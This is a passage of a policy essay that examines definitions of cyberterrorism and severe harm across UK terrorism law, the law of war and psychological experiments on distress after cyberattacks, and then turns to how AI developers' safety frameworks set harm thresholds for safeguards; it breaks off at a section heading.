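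For the remaining cases, Carlile relied on prosecutors' discretion. He accepted that the definition could cover non-terrorist acts, but knew of no modern case in which political bias, bad faith or dishonesty had led to a decision to prosecute. A Home Office minister told him there was no evidence that the definition's breadth had caused problems. The record since then gives this view some support. Hall (2023), then independent reviewer, found in *The Terrorism Acts in 2021* that prosecutors had used the electronic-system clause against only one person, over a physical plot to damage transmitter masts. They had apparently never used it against a hacker in more than two decades.

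Prosecutors' restraint is a limited safeguard, however. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025) recounts that in 2013 the UK Supreme Court called relying on such restraint "intrinsically unattractive", because people may not know in advance whether an act would be terrorism. Prosecutors also have no say over the powers police use before any prosecution. In 2013 officers at Heathrow used a terrorism power to stop David Miranda and took his encrypted storage devices. His spouse, a journalist, was reporting on Edward Snowden's leaks. The case did not involve the clause on electronic systems, but the power to stop people depends on the same definition of terrorism.

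Restraint can also be uneven. David Anderson, Carlile's successor as reviewer, warned that police reluctance to apply the full definition might lead them to reserve the word "terrorism" for the groups that people stereotypically associate with it. A government can also change its practice without changing the law. *What would a good definition of terrorism look like?*, by the civil liberties group Liberty, notes that the ban on the protest group Palestine Action was the first to rest on property damage, although serious property damage had been in the definition since 2000. The rare use of the electronic-system clause so far is therefore weak evidence about how a future government will use it.

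The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law's commission proposed replacing "influence" with "coerce, compel or subvert". Serious property damage would also no longer count as terrorism unless it created a serious risk to life, national security, or public health and safety, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. The commission had in mind cases like the 2020 toppling of slave trader Edward Colston's statue in Bristol.

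But it left the electronic-system clause unchanged. Oddly, this means that protesters who crashed a museum's website to coerce the government could be terrorists under its definition, while protesters who pulled down a statue for the same reason usually would not be. The clause also covers physical damage, as the case of the transmitter masts shows, so smashing a company's servers might fall within the proposed definition even though smashing its windows normally would not.

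### What limits a broad clause

The British clause on electronic systems would be almost unusable on its own, since it would classify every ransomware gang as a terrorist group. The requirements of aim and cause prevent that. Other legislatures rely mainly on different limits. Canada restricts which systems count, Australia exempts protest, and the EU covers only attacks that could seriously damage a country.

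These limits exclude different cases. A motive requirement excludes a criminal gang that shuts down a country's hospitals for money, however many patients suffer. A protest exemption might excuse activists who cause large financial losses, but it would not excuse the gang. A rule that covers only essential systems excludes an attack on a minor website, whatever the attacker's motive.

A rule that copies the harm clause from a terrorism law without its other conditions is much broader than the one the legislature wrote. This is a particular problem for AI developers, who usually cannot know a future user's motive when they set a threshold. A developer that wanted to count disruption as a severe harm would have to limit the description of the harm itself, by specifying which systems matter, how long they must be down and what the outage must cause.

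## The argument for "sufficient harm" in place of physical damage

Legislatures keep minor disruption out of their terrorism laws mainly by restricting which motives, systems or consequences count. Straub would instead rely on the seriousness of the harm. In his 2020 paper in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, he argues that an attack should count as cyberterrorism if it causes serious enough suffering, even if it injures nobody and causes no physical damage.

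### From physical damage to suffering

Straub thinks scholars may have inherited the requirement of physical damage "too readily" from writing on ordinary terrorism, where the usual weapons are bombs and guns. He claims that cyberattacks can make people suffer badly without any physical damage, citing experiments in which cyberattacks left people angry and stressed. He concludes that the magnitude of the intended harm, whether physical or psychological, should decide whether an attack is cyberterrorism.

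Straub's conclusion depends on a premise he never quite states, that the purpose of the category "cyberterrorism" is to pick out attacks that make people suffer. Someone who thinks its purpose is to pick out violence can accept everything he writes about distress and still keep the physical-damage test.

Straub is probably right about where the requirement of violence came from, since Pollitt's definition closely follows a US statute on terrorism that includes it. But a rule with an accidental origin can still be good. Pollitt and Stohl wanted to keep cyberterrorism separate from ordinary computer crime, and Straub concedes that looking for physical consequences helps make clear what counts as cyberterrorism. He objects that it also draws attention to chemical plants and transport, and away from suffering that is harder to see.

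Straub overstates how firmly the field holds that cyberterrorism requires violence or physical damage. He writes that most scholars often treat one or the other as necessary, and cites Jarvis and Macdonald's report on the 2012 survey. But fewer than half of that survey's respondents chose violence as an important element, let alone a necessary one. The overstatement may be partly due to Straub's literature search, which he acknowledges favoured older publications.

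He also uses "physical" more broadly than most people would. He says scholars disagree about the nature of the physical harm, "loss of life versus serious economic damage", which makes economic loss a kind of physical harm. A hack that ruins a stock exchange would therefore already pass the test he wants to replace. He wants to add to the definition attacks that cause neither physical damage nor significant economic loss.

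His definition covers both attacks and threats of attack, under these conditions:

- The attackers are non-state agents, "known and unknown", who act through cyberspace against information, people or physical structures.
- They intend to inflict "destructive harm".
- The intended harm compromises national security, or it causes or could cause civilian suffering that is "sufficiently serious regardless of whether it is the consequence of physical damage".

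Straub calls the destructive harm the primary effect and physical damage a secondary effect, which may or may not follow. He borrows the distinction from research on natural disasters, where an earthquake's shaking is the primary effect and the landslides, fires or tsunami it sets off are secondary. If hackers wiped a hospital's patient records, the loss of the records would presumably be the primary effect, and the death of a patient who then received the wrong drug would be a secondary one. The attack could therefore qualify as cyberterrorism even if every patient survived.

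The distinction works less well when the attackers want physical damage, because Straub defines primary harm by intention and secondary harm by physical form. If attackers open a dam to drown a town, the deaths belong to both categories. Straub also doesn't say which category distress belongs to, although distress is his main reason for proposing a new definition. This matters little, because the last condition covers serious suffering whatever its cause.

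### Damage in the law of war

Straub took the phrase "sufficiently serious" from the ethics of cyberwarfare, where the physical-damage test has a well-known legal counterpart. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) sets out how a group of experts think existing international law applies to cyber operations. The legal test is now Rule 92 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, which replaced the first edition. Under that rule, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

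The rule applies only in armed conflict. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, explains that several of the main protections for civilians cover only operations that count as attacks. These include the ban on harming civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. An army whose operation does not count as an attack therefore has fewer duties towards the people it affects.

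A physical-damage test of this kind still covers a good deal of disruption. If a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity and patients in intensive care die, the deaths count, and several governments have confirmed that such foreseeable indirect effects do too. The test is harder to apply when a system stops working and nothing worse happens. *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace* describes how the Tallinn experts split over such cases. A majority accepted lost functionality as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical components. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* applies this view to an operation that ruins computer consoles beyond repair, and concludes that it would be an attack. The same consoles might not count as damaged if restoring their data would get them working again, even if that took as long as replacing them.

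Governments also disagree about whether an attack requires physical harm or whether loss of functionality is enough. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, find this division among the 36 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. The CCDCOE page quotes many of these positions. Israel insists on physical damage, and argues that electronic warfare, psychological warfare and economic sanctions have never counted as attacks. France expressly rejects the Tallinn view. It counts an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service and the adversary has to act to restore it, even when the effect is temporary. Costa Rica counts ransomware that encrypts data as an attack. Ireland takes the broader view, arguing that an operation to disable a civilian power or banking network might otherwise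 escape the rules that protect civilians.

Most of the broader positions amount to a disruption test, which is not what Straub proposes. France's test is whether the system works, regardless of whether anybody is distressed. France even excludes taking an adversary's propaganda site offline. Pakistan comes closer to Straub, since it includes using digital technology to spread "fear and chaos" among civilians through disinformation.

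Straub's other sources are also about war. The military ethicist George Lucas criticises legal approaches to cyber conflict in *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* (2017) and proposes an ethical one. In an earlier chapter, as summarised in a review of the essay collection *Binary Bullets*, Lucas suggested that a cyberattack is equivalent to armed force whenever it does as much harm as a conventional attack would. This test also depends on the magnitude of harm, but it uses conventional attacks as a benchmark.

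The philosopher Fritz Allhoff, one of the editors of that collection, goes further and, according to Straub, would drop the idea of physical harm altogether and ask whether the harm is "sufficiently serious". Straub calls this a rule-utilitarian idea, meaning that one should choose the rule with the best overall results. Allhoff grants that a defender of the old test could describe an attack on the stock market as damage to objects in the real world. But he doubts that the words "real world" add anything, since cyberspace is also part of the world, and he would rather replace the definition than stretch it.

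Allhoff (2017) made this proposal in a four-page review of Lucas's *Ethics and Cyber Warfare*, and most of the review is presumably about the book. Straub's remaining source is *Cyber Humanity in Cyber War* (2020), a six-page conference paper by Jorge Barbosa. Straub credits Barbosa with the point that psychological suffering tends to go unnoticed because nobody can see it, and with the proposal that humanitarian rules for cyberwar should have a separate framework based on civilian well-being. Neither work is long enough to develop a full account of how serious harm must be to count as sufficient, and Straub does not add one.

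### A browsing history and a social network

In Straub's first example, a cyberterrorist publishes somebody's browsing history and online sexual activity, and the victim becomes anxious or depressed, perhaps only for a while. Straub opposes the view that the seriousness of this harm depends on whether it leads to something like divorce, job loss or suicide, which he calls "kinetic end-states". He blames this view on consequentialism, the theory that an act's results determine whether it is right or wrong.

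This diagnosis is odd. Neither depression nor divorce is physical damage, but both result from the attack, so a consequentialist has every reason to count depression too. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, have always counted suffering, and Straub calls the basis of his own definition utilitarian. He actually disagrees with people who count only the results that an outsider can observe.

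The example shows that exposure can hurt someone badly, and that it would be perverse to wait for a suicide before calling the harm serious, but it is much weaker as an example of terrorism. Straub stipulates that the attacker is a cyberterrorist, and apart from that label the attacker could be a vengeful former partner. The case would look more like terrorism if a group published the histories of ten million people to make a government change a law, but that version adds victims and a political aim without making any one person's suffering worse.

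Straub's other example, an attack that takes down a major social network such as Facebook, is larger in scale than the browsing history example. He suggests that such an attack might do "sufficient harm" to the lives of millions of citizens. He asks whether governments have a duty to protect such sites, but does not estimate how bad the attack would be.

The harm from an attack on a social media site depends mostly on how long the site is down and what its users lose. A two-hour outage would annoy most users, while a month-long one would hurt businesses that sell through the site and people who have no other way to reach their relatives. Permanently deleting users' content would be worse still. Lisa Lucile Owens's essay *Justice and Warfare in Cyberspace* (2015) uses an estimated average value of $174.17 per account, supposes that a quarter of Russia's population is on Facebook, and puts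 the damage from erasing their content at about $5.2 billion. (This is a little low, since a quarter of Russia's roughly 144 million people is 36 million, which gives $6.3 billion.) Owens adds that many people would find the loss devastating in a way that the dollar figure does not reflect.

On either figure, the deletion would cause several times as much damage as the billion-dollar attack on banks that Denning gave as a clear case of cyberterrorism. A definition that counts economic loss would probably already include the deletion. Straub's test would make a difference only for the emotional loss that the price leaves out, and neither he nor Owens measures that loss.

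It is also unclear whether "sufficiently serious" refers to each person's suffering or to the total. If each person's suffering is judged separately, the Facebook outage may never qualify, however many people it affects. If the total counts, an hour of mild irritation for a billion people could outweigh the severe depression of the person whose browsing history was published.

### How far the definition departs from earlier ones

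Straub presents his proposal as a sharp break with the past, but part of the contrast comes from a shortened quotation. He quotes Denning as requiring that an attack "result in violence against persons or property", followed by an ellipsis. This omits her alternative criterion, enough harm to generate fear, and her example of severe economic loss. Whiting and colleagues quote the alternative criterion in full. A reader who knew Denning only from Straub's paper would think she strictly required physical damage.

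Denning came even closer to Straub in *Is Cyber Terror Next?*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. She required an attack to be "sufficiently destructive or disruptive" to frighten people as much as physical terrorism does, and her examples included extended power cuts. So a sufficiency test that did not require physical damage existed well before 2020. Unlike Straub's, it also had a standard of comparison.

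Straub's own summary of what most scholars agree on also undermines the contrast, because it includes "intense fear among citizens" as an alternative to human and economic casualties. He criticises an early version of Plotnek and Slay's definition for requiring "real-world consequences", although he notes that they wanted to include psychological effects. Their 2021 version keeps the phrase and expressly includes psychosocial consequences.

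Straub's criticism fits Kenney much better than Denning, since Kenney requires physical harm as well as fear. Compared with Denning, Straub mainly adds suffering other than fear, such as depression, humiliation or a lasting loss of confidence in technology. An attack that left a population miserable but not afraid could qualify under Straub's definition, but not under Denning's unless it was also violent.

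### How much suffering, and from whom

"Sufficiently serious" implies a minimum without specifying it. The other tests of harm are also imprecise, but most of them include something to check.

| Test | Harm that counts | What makes it enough |
|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual*, Rule 92 | Death, injury, damage or destruction | One can reasonably expect it to happen |
| France, on attacks in war | A system no longer provides its service | The adversary has to act to restore it |
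| Lucas, on armed force | Harm or damage | It equals the harm from a conventional attack |
| Denning's essay | Destruction or disruption | It generates fear comparable to that from physical terrorism |
| Straub | Compromised national security, or actual or potential civilian suffering | The suffering is "sufficiently serious" |

Vague words are common in law, and courts can clarify them over time. The UK's Terrorism Act relies heavily on "serious" and "seriously". Straub's definition depends on the word more than the Act does, because he wants magnitude to be the main thing that separates cyberterrorism from lesser attacks. That requires some way to compare a month of anxiety with a broken leg, and to add up either across a population. "Sufficiently serious" also applies only to suffering, so an attack that compromises national security can qualify with no stated minimum.

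The CyberPeace Institute (2023), a non-profit in Geneva, has since held an expert workshop to test a method for assessing the harm from cyberattacks. It defines harm as a negative impact on victims' physical, psychological, social or economic well-being, on their security, or on the environment. This definition is useful because it includes distress and social harm, but it does not set a level at which any of these harms becomes serious.

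Straub's definition also does not require a political, religious or ideological motive. This is surprising, because his summary of the scholarly consensus excludes attacks made purely for personal or financial gain, and he complains that people confuse cyberterrorism with cybercrime. The IT Law Wiki describes a similar approach, under which a sufficiently frightening attack is cyberterrorism "even if done by criminals".

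Any reading of the definition that covers ordinary political terrorism will also cover some ordinary crime. A gang that shuts down a region's hospitals for ransom uses harm to patients as a means of getting money. A political group that shuts down the hospitals to change a law also uses the harm as a means. If using harm as a means doesn't count as intending it, the definition excludes many political terrorists as well as the gang.

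Restricting the definition to non-state attackers creates a different problem. Straub mentions WannaCry, the 2017 attack that infected over 300,000 computers in 150 countries and did billions in damage. The suspects were hackers backed by North Korea, so his definition would exclude the attack, though it could include an identical one by a criminal gang. Yet he also includes "unknown" agents, because he argues that investigators may be unable to identify the attackers. In that case, they also cannot know that the attackers are non-state agents.

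Omitting motive may be the right choice for an AI developer's severity threshold, even though it looks like a mistake in a definition of terrorism. A developer that wants to prevent attacks on hospitals needs safeguards against gangs as much as against terrorist groups, so the threshold doesn't have to separate terrorists from other criminals.

Straub's definition includes attacks that only "have the potential" to cause suffering. This is reasonable because it covers attacks that fail, but he sets no minimum probability. Someone who breaks into a hospital network has the potential to harm every patient in the building, however unlikely that is. The requirement of intent excludes an intruder who is just curious, but not an incompetent group with terrible intentions and almost no chance of success.

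The law of war offers a better test than the mere potential for harm. The Tallinn rule covers reasonably expected harm, and Israel, as quoted on the CCDCOE page, also requires that the consequences have some likelihood and follow closely enough from the operation. AI thresholds need a similar limit, because a capable general-purpose model could contribute to almost any harm, and a threshold based on potential alone would cover every such model.

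### Surveillance and emergency powers

A wider definition of a threat can also give governments wider powers. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" when a politician presents an issue as a matter of security and so claims the right to deal with it by exceptional means. Straub discusses this objection before giving his definition. He cites mass surveillance and the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's argument that governments suspend laws in an emergency and that the suspension then becomes normal. His most recent example is the digital tracking that more than 60 countries adopted in some form during the COVID-19 pandemic. He leaves open whether they would all give it up afterwards.

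The category a government picks affects the nature and scale of its response, according to a Freedom to Tinker (2015) post on the line between cyberterrorism and "cybervandalism". If a government could call the exposure of browsing histories terrorism, it could use counter-terrorism powers against people who would otherwise face a hacking charge or a privacy lawsuit.

Straub responds that officials who take the threat seriously must still be accountable. He argues that countermeasures should not be indiscriminate or politically convenient, and he distinguishes protecting essential online services from clamping down on the internet. Since attackers are hard to identify, he wants governments to spend less effort on finding cyberterrorists and more on fixing weaknesses in computer systems. This approach gives the police little reason to read people's messages. He also wants citizens to have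 some oversight of security measures.

These are sensible policies, but nothing in the definition requires a government to adopt them. A legislature could use Straub's wording with the powers it already has. In Britain, the definition of terrorism determines whom officers can stop at an airport, and a broader definition would widen that power whatever Straub thought about surveillance. He says he wants to start a research programme, but he also argues that legal progress depends on the international community defining cyberterrorism convincingly, so he can hardly object if lawmakers use his definition.

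Applying Allhoff's idea to terrorism raises a further problem, because an argument for counting psychological harm in war does not automatically carry over to terrorism law. In an armed conflict, a broader definition of "attack" mostly protects civilians by bringing more military operations under the rules on sparing them, whereas a broader definition in terrorism law mostly expands what the state may do to civilians.

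Crossing a severity threshold for AI has milder consequences, since it obliges a developer to add safeguards but gives the police no new powers. The objection still has some force, because those safeguards can include monitoring what users ask a model and refusing some requests. If almost any distress could count as sufficient harm, a developer could justify a great deal of monitoring.

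## Experiments on fear and distress after cyberattacks

Straub cites experiments on anger and stress to support his definition but does not use them to set the level at which suffering becomes serious. Most experiments of this kind come from a single group of researchers around the political psychologist Daphna Canetti at the University of Haifa in Israel. The researchers expose people to simulated cyberattacks, then measure how those people feel and what they want their government to do.

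### Distress without deaths

Canetti, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *How Cyberattacks Terrorize*, faked a cyberattack on some of their participants. Dozens of people answered questions at a computer, according to the University of Haifa's own account, and the researchers chose at random whom to hack. They also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in participants' saliva. The hacked participants perceived more threat than the others, and the researchers proposed that the rise in cortisol linked the hack to that perception.

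The researchers also sent text messages to the participants' own phones. Axios (2017) reported that this convinced participants the attacker was targeting them and not just the laboratory's computer. The messages made the attack feel more personal without doing any more damage, which makes it harder to infer the damage from how people felt.

The group's other early studies used video. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi (2016), in *The psychological effects of cyber terrorism*, concluded that the effects can rival those of traditional terrorism, depending on who the attackers and victims are. Their longer article, *Cyberterrorism: Its effects on psychological well-being, public confidence and political attitudes* (2017), covers three studies with 1,124, 909 and 592 people. Participants watched clips of simulated attacks, some lethal and some not. Exposure was associated with stress, anxiety, insecurity,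 and support for internet surveillance and a military response, including conventional strikes. The researchers found this pattern whether the attacks caused only economic loss or killed or injured people, but they do not claim that it was equally strong in both cases.

Backhaus, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *A cyberterrorism effect?*, looked at lethality more closely. They made news reports of major cyberattacks on water infrastructure and measured anger and stress using questionnaires and cortisol. According to a later review by the same group, the study included 231 people in the United States, England and Israel. The reports raised both anger and stress, but stress more. Neither reaction depended on whether the attack killed anyone, and neither differed from the reaction to conventional terrorism.

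With 231 people split among several groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between lethal and non-lethal attacks. Backhaus and colleagues list cortisol among their measures of heightened stress, yet report that it stayed constant across conditions, which is puzzling. If it did stay constant, only the questionnaire results differed between groups. Watching the news may cause a weaker physical response than believing that a hacker has your phone number.

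### Distress as a measure of gravity

Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023), in *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, argue that the gravity of a cyberattack should be calculated from the psychological distress it causes, which they treat as a combination of anxiety, anger and perceived threat. They concede that no objective threshold of significant distress exists, so they compare cyberattacks with conventional terrorism. Everyone accepts that conventional terrorism can cause severe distress, they reason, so if cyberattacks cause as much, the harm must be meaningful.

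They pooled 18 of the group's experiments from 2015 to 2021, with 6,020 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and included unpublished results so as not to favour striking ones. They express each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

People who saw a cyberattack were very slightly less distressed than people who saw a conventional attack (*d* = −0.07, 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.00), but much more distressed than people who saw no attack (*d* = 0.70). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a cyberattack was more distressed than about 76% of those who saw no attack.

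This is good evidence that the method of attack makes little difference, but it does not show that a non-physical attack is as distressing as a bombing. To isolate the method, the researchers included only experiments in which both attacks had the same outcome. The result means that a derailment upsets people about equally whether a bomber or a hacker causes it. Testing whether a non-physical attack is as distressing as terrorism would require comparing a hack that kills nobody with a bomb that kills people. Backhaus and colleagues come closer to that comparison, but with far fewer participants.

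The experiments also measured a different kind of distress from the one the proposal is about. Shandler and colleagues exclude "transient or minor emotional responses" from their definition, but the anxiety questionnaire measures how people feel at the moment, shortly after watching a video. Someone who scores high may feel fine a few hours later.

### Deaths and the demand for state action

The results differ when the researchers ask about policy. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) tested 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, 180 in a pilot and 1,848 in the main experiment in October 2018. They made realistic television reports of attacks on the railways, with real broadcasters' logos, and told participants the footage was authentic.

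In the lethal version of the video, a train derails, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, the attackers steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each version had a cyber and a conventional form, making four groups, and a fifth group saw no video. Participants then rated their anger and anxiety on six-point scales, along with their support for cyber and missile strikes against military or civilian targets.

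All four groups that saw an attack were angrier and more anxious than the fifth, in every country. Support for retaliation was as high after the lethal cyberattack as after the lethal conventional one, but about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack. For comparison, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale went with 0.2 to 0.3 points more support. Shandler and colleagues call this difference between lethal and non-lethal cyberattacks a "lethality threshold". They also found that anger linked the attacks to support for retaliation, while anxiety and perceived threat did not.

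The threshold is less clear than its name suggests. The group that saw no video supported retaliation as strongly as the groups that saw the deadliest reports. The researchers suspected that these people had imagined a mass-casualty attack when the questionnaire asked about one, and a follow-up with 737 people supported this. The explanation is plausible, but the lethal reports still did not raise support above the level people expressed without a video, while the non-lethal cyber report lowered it. Support hardly varied among American respondents, so the overall result comes mostly from Britain and Israel.

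The two versions also differ in much more than the number of deaths, since one is a train wreck and the other is card fraud. Shandler and colleagues suggest that people may have associated the non-lethal cyberattack with ordinary cybercrime. Nobody in the experiment saw a hack that left a region without power for three weeks but killed no one. The threshold might therefore depend on physical destruction or the size of the attack rather than on death.

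*Experimenting with Threat* (Snider, Hefetz and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments in which British participants saw news reports of cyber or conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. Only lethal attacks raised support for surveillance, and perceived threats to security and the economy explained much of this effect.

Snider, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, put 163 Israelis in a virtual-reality railway station. For 118 of them, a train derailed and exploded, with smoke and screaming, and a news broadcast then blamed seven deaths on either a bomb or a hack. The other 45 watched the train arrive normally. Afterwards the participants answered two questions on surveillance, one about security cameras and one about monitoring private conversations on social networks.

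Even this lethal attack produced no significant rise in support for surveillance. Among people who saw the hack or no attack, those who perceived a greater threat to the nation supported surveillance more, but there was no such link among people who saw the bombing. The researchers measured perceived threat after the simulation, and the link may simply reflect that people who worry more about national security already tend to favor surveillance. The sample was small, and the participants were all Jewish Israelis, many of whom may have had firm views on surveillance before the simulation. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues point out in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* that most studies of this question look at a single country.

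### How both findings can be true

| Reaction | Study | Did it depend on deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, anxiety and insecurity | Gross, Canetti and Vashdi | No |
| Anger and stress | Backhaus and colleagues | No |
| Support for surveillance and a military response | Gross, Canetti and Vashdi | No |
| Support for retaliatory strikes | Shandler and colleagues | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Support for surveillance in Britain | Snider and colleagues | Yes |
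| Support for surveillance in Israel | Snider and colleagues | Unknown: all the attacks were lethal, and support did not rise |

The findings on emotion and retaliation are consistent because they concern different questions. A passenger whose card has been emptied can be furious and still think a missile strike would be absurd, because supporting a strike requires a view about what response would be proportionate, and being angry does not. Angrier participants in the rail experiment were more supportive of retaliation, but anger was apparently not enough to make them see a theft as an act of war.

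The finding in the third row of the table is harder to reconcile with the others, because Gross, Canetti and Vashdi found support for forceful policies after non-lethal attacks too. Differences in the countries, the videos or the policies that the researchers asked about could explain this. Using a different comparison group could also matter a lot, given how the people who saw no video behaved in the rail experiment. Whatever the reason, the evidence that non-lethal attacks can cause distress is stronger than the evidence that people make political demands only after deaths.

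In their 2023 article, Shandler and colleagues write that even nondestructive cyberattacks lead "directly to public demands for a military response", and they cite the rail experiment among their evidence that cyberattacks produce such demands. In that experiment, however, support for retaliation was weakest after the attack that destroyed nothing.

The lethality finding also does not justify counting only deaths in a severity threshold for AI. People who oppose a missile strike over stolen money may still badly want somebody to prevent the theft. Harms too small to justify a military strike can still give a developer strong reason to add safeguards.

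### Fear as a yardstick

A developer could use distress to compare a poisoned reservoir and a leaked medical archive on one scale, but these studies provide limited evidence about victims' distress. Except in the fake hack, participants saw a report or a simulation of an attack on other people, so the researchers measured reactions to coverage.

People have to hear about an attack to be frightened by it. If fear determined severity, a bank could make a breach less serious by concealing it, and a television channel could make it more serious by showing dramatic footage. The rail experiment also does not show how much of the distress came from the attack and how much from watching grim news, because no group saw a report of an ordinary rail accident.

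People also fear cyberattacks out of proportion to the damage they have done so far. In a 2021 Gallup poll that Shandler and colleagues cite, more than 82% of Americans called cyberterrorism a critical threat, while 72% said the same of infectious diseases, even during a pandemic. Shandler and colleagues write of "outsize public panic relative to their actual destructive potential". They think the panic is a harm in its own right, which is reasonable, but panic that is out of proportion to the damage can't be used to measure how destructive an attack was.

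Shandler and colleagues note that civilians grow accustomed to violence they expect. A scale based on fear might therefore rate the fiftieth attack on a hospital as much less severe than the first, even if both harmed patients equally.

A recent series of attacks on American water systems contrasts with the scenario that Backhaus and colleagues invented. In *Not Just the Immediate Damage*, published in August 2026 by INSS, an Israeli security institute, Amit Cohen reports that attackers changed passwords and settings and cut operators off from their controls. Some systems lost pressure or flooded, but no drinking water is known to have been contaminated. Engineers can establish these effects without a survey. Cohen also argues that the immediate damage understates the danger because the attackers can use what they learn about the systems to do worse later, a reason unrelated to fear.

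An AI developer sets its harm threshold before any attack, so a developer that counted fear as harm would also have to predict news coverage. Publicity, including the developer's own public warnings, could then move the threshold even if the model stayed the same. An attack on a power grid would count as more severe after a run of alarming stories about AI and power grids, and as less severe after a year in which the public was bored with the subject.

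### Lasting distress and lost trust

Distress still matters. Shandler, Dor and Canetti begin *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* with the FBI's 2022 announcement that it had thwarted a cyberattack on a Boston hospital. Nobody died, and the hackers took no money or data. The researchers argue that people who count only such losses miss how cyberattacks can traumatise the public and weaken trust in government. Losing public trust in hospitals or elections is a real harm to a country, even if every computer still works.

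The best field evidence in this research comes from Germany. In September 2020, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, shut down systems at a hospital in Düsseldorf. About three weeks later, researchers surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state. Residents who knew of the attack had less confidence that the government could prevent future ones than those who did not. Because the attack was real, this survey avoids the main weakness of the laboratory studies.

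Shandler, Dor and Canetti describe the result as a "precipitous and enduring" fall in trust, but neither adjective is justified. The difference was about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, and a survey taken once cannot show that it endured. The survey cannot strictly show a fall either, because it compared people who had heard of the attack with people who had not, and the two groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers matched the groups on characteristics such as age and income, which makes an earlier difference less likely but does not rule it out.

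People who knew of the attack felt more anger and dread than those who didn't, but not significantly more anxiety, which rose reliably in the rail experiment. Anger was associated with more confidence in the government, and dread with less. Among people who knew the most about the incident, dread was lower and the loss of confidence was no longer clear. If knowing more about an attack makes people less afraid of it, then part of the fear comes from not knowing what happened.

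The attack on the Düsseldorf hospital is also not a clear example of harm without physical consequences. The hospital had to send a patient who needed urgent treatment to another city, and she died. Shandler and colleagues say in their 2021 article that the attack led to her death, and headlines at the time linked the two. Some of the dread may have been fear of dying on the way to another hospital.

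Members of the same group have questioned the broader claim that cyberattacks erode political trust. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti called the logic behind this claim untested and ran experiments on it with 607 people in the United States, 594 in Britain and 627 in Israel. Even a good experiment of this kind measures trust soon after a simulated attack, so it would not show whether a real attack left people distrustful a year later.

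International lawyers have tried to separate lasting mental harm from ordinary fear. As Shandler and colleagues recount, the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* thought it reasonable to count severe mental suffering as equivalent to injury when deciding whether a cyber operation is an attack. But they excluded inconvenience, irritation, stress, fear and a decline in morale from the civilian harm that an army must weigh against its military advantage. Experts convened by the Red Cross similarly recognised serious, well-documented conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and described mental harm as more than a minor or temporary impairment, though it need not be permanent.

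Shandler and colleagues think this line is too strict, because the kinds of distress it leaves out can add up to as much suffering as terrorism causes. They may be right, but they admit that their experiments do not directly measure whether distress reaches the level the lawyers require. The experiments could hardly do so, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, screened out people with symptoms of PTSD or recent trauma from the rail study, and people with a diagnosis of PTSD or depression from the virtual-reality study. These may well be the people whom a real attack would harm most. The average reactions in the laboratory could therefore exaggerate how long distress lasts in most people and still miss severe harm in a few.

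A severity threshold could include lasting mental harm without measuring severity by fear. It could count people who develop a diagnosable illness, or who cannot work or sleep normally for months, but exclude people who were only upset by the news. Shandler and colleagues point out that PTSD takes time to appear and skill to diagnose, so it is a poor guide for a commander who must respond to an attack within days. A developer setting a threshold in advance has more time, and could estimate such harm from what happened to victims of earlier attacks. Researchers would need to follow those victims for a year or more, instead of questioning viewers right after a video.

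## How AI companies define severe harm and tie it to safeguards

Three leading developers define the worst harms they want to prevent, and none of their definitions mentions lasting mental harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm by the number of deaths and grave injuries or the amount of economic damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the word "severe" and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic", but neither gives a figure.

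All three companies still start with a harm, identify the abilities a model would need to cause it, test for those abilities, and apply safeguards if they find them.

### From a harm to a safeguard

In OpenAI's biological category, the severe harm is mass death from a biological weapon. One way this could happen is that a model helps "novices", people with a basic technical background who could not make a known pathogen by themselves. OpenAI therefore rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in making one, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's evaluations for this cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. A model rated High must have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it.

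OpenAI's upper level, Critical, concerns the same severe harm as its High level. A High model makes existing routes to that harm easier, while a Critical model opens a route with no real precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI estimates that spreading this ability could cause millions of deaths. It requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whether or not it plans a release.

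OpenAI rates a model High in the cyber category if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. The danger it describes is a larger volume of existing kinds of cyberattack, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It does not explain how this would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. WannaCry, one of the worst attacks so far, caused billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say whether it is adding up the damage from many attacks or expects a single attack far worse than any so far.

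### OpenAI's two sets of figures

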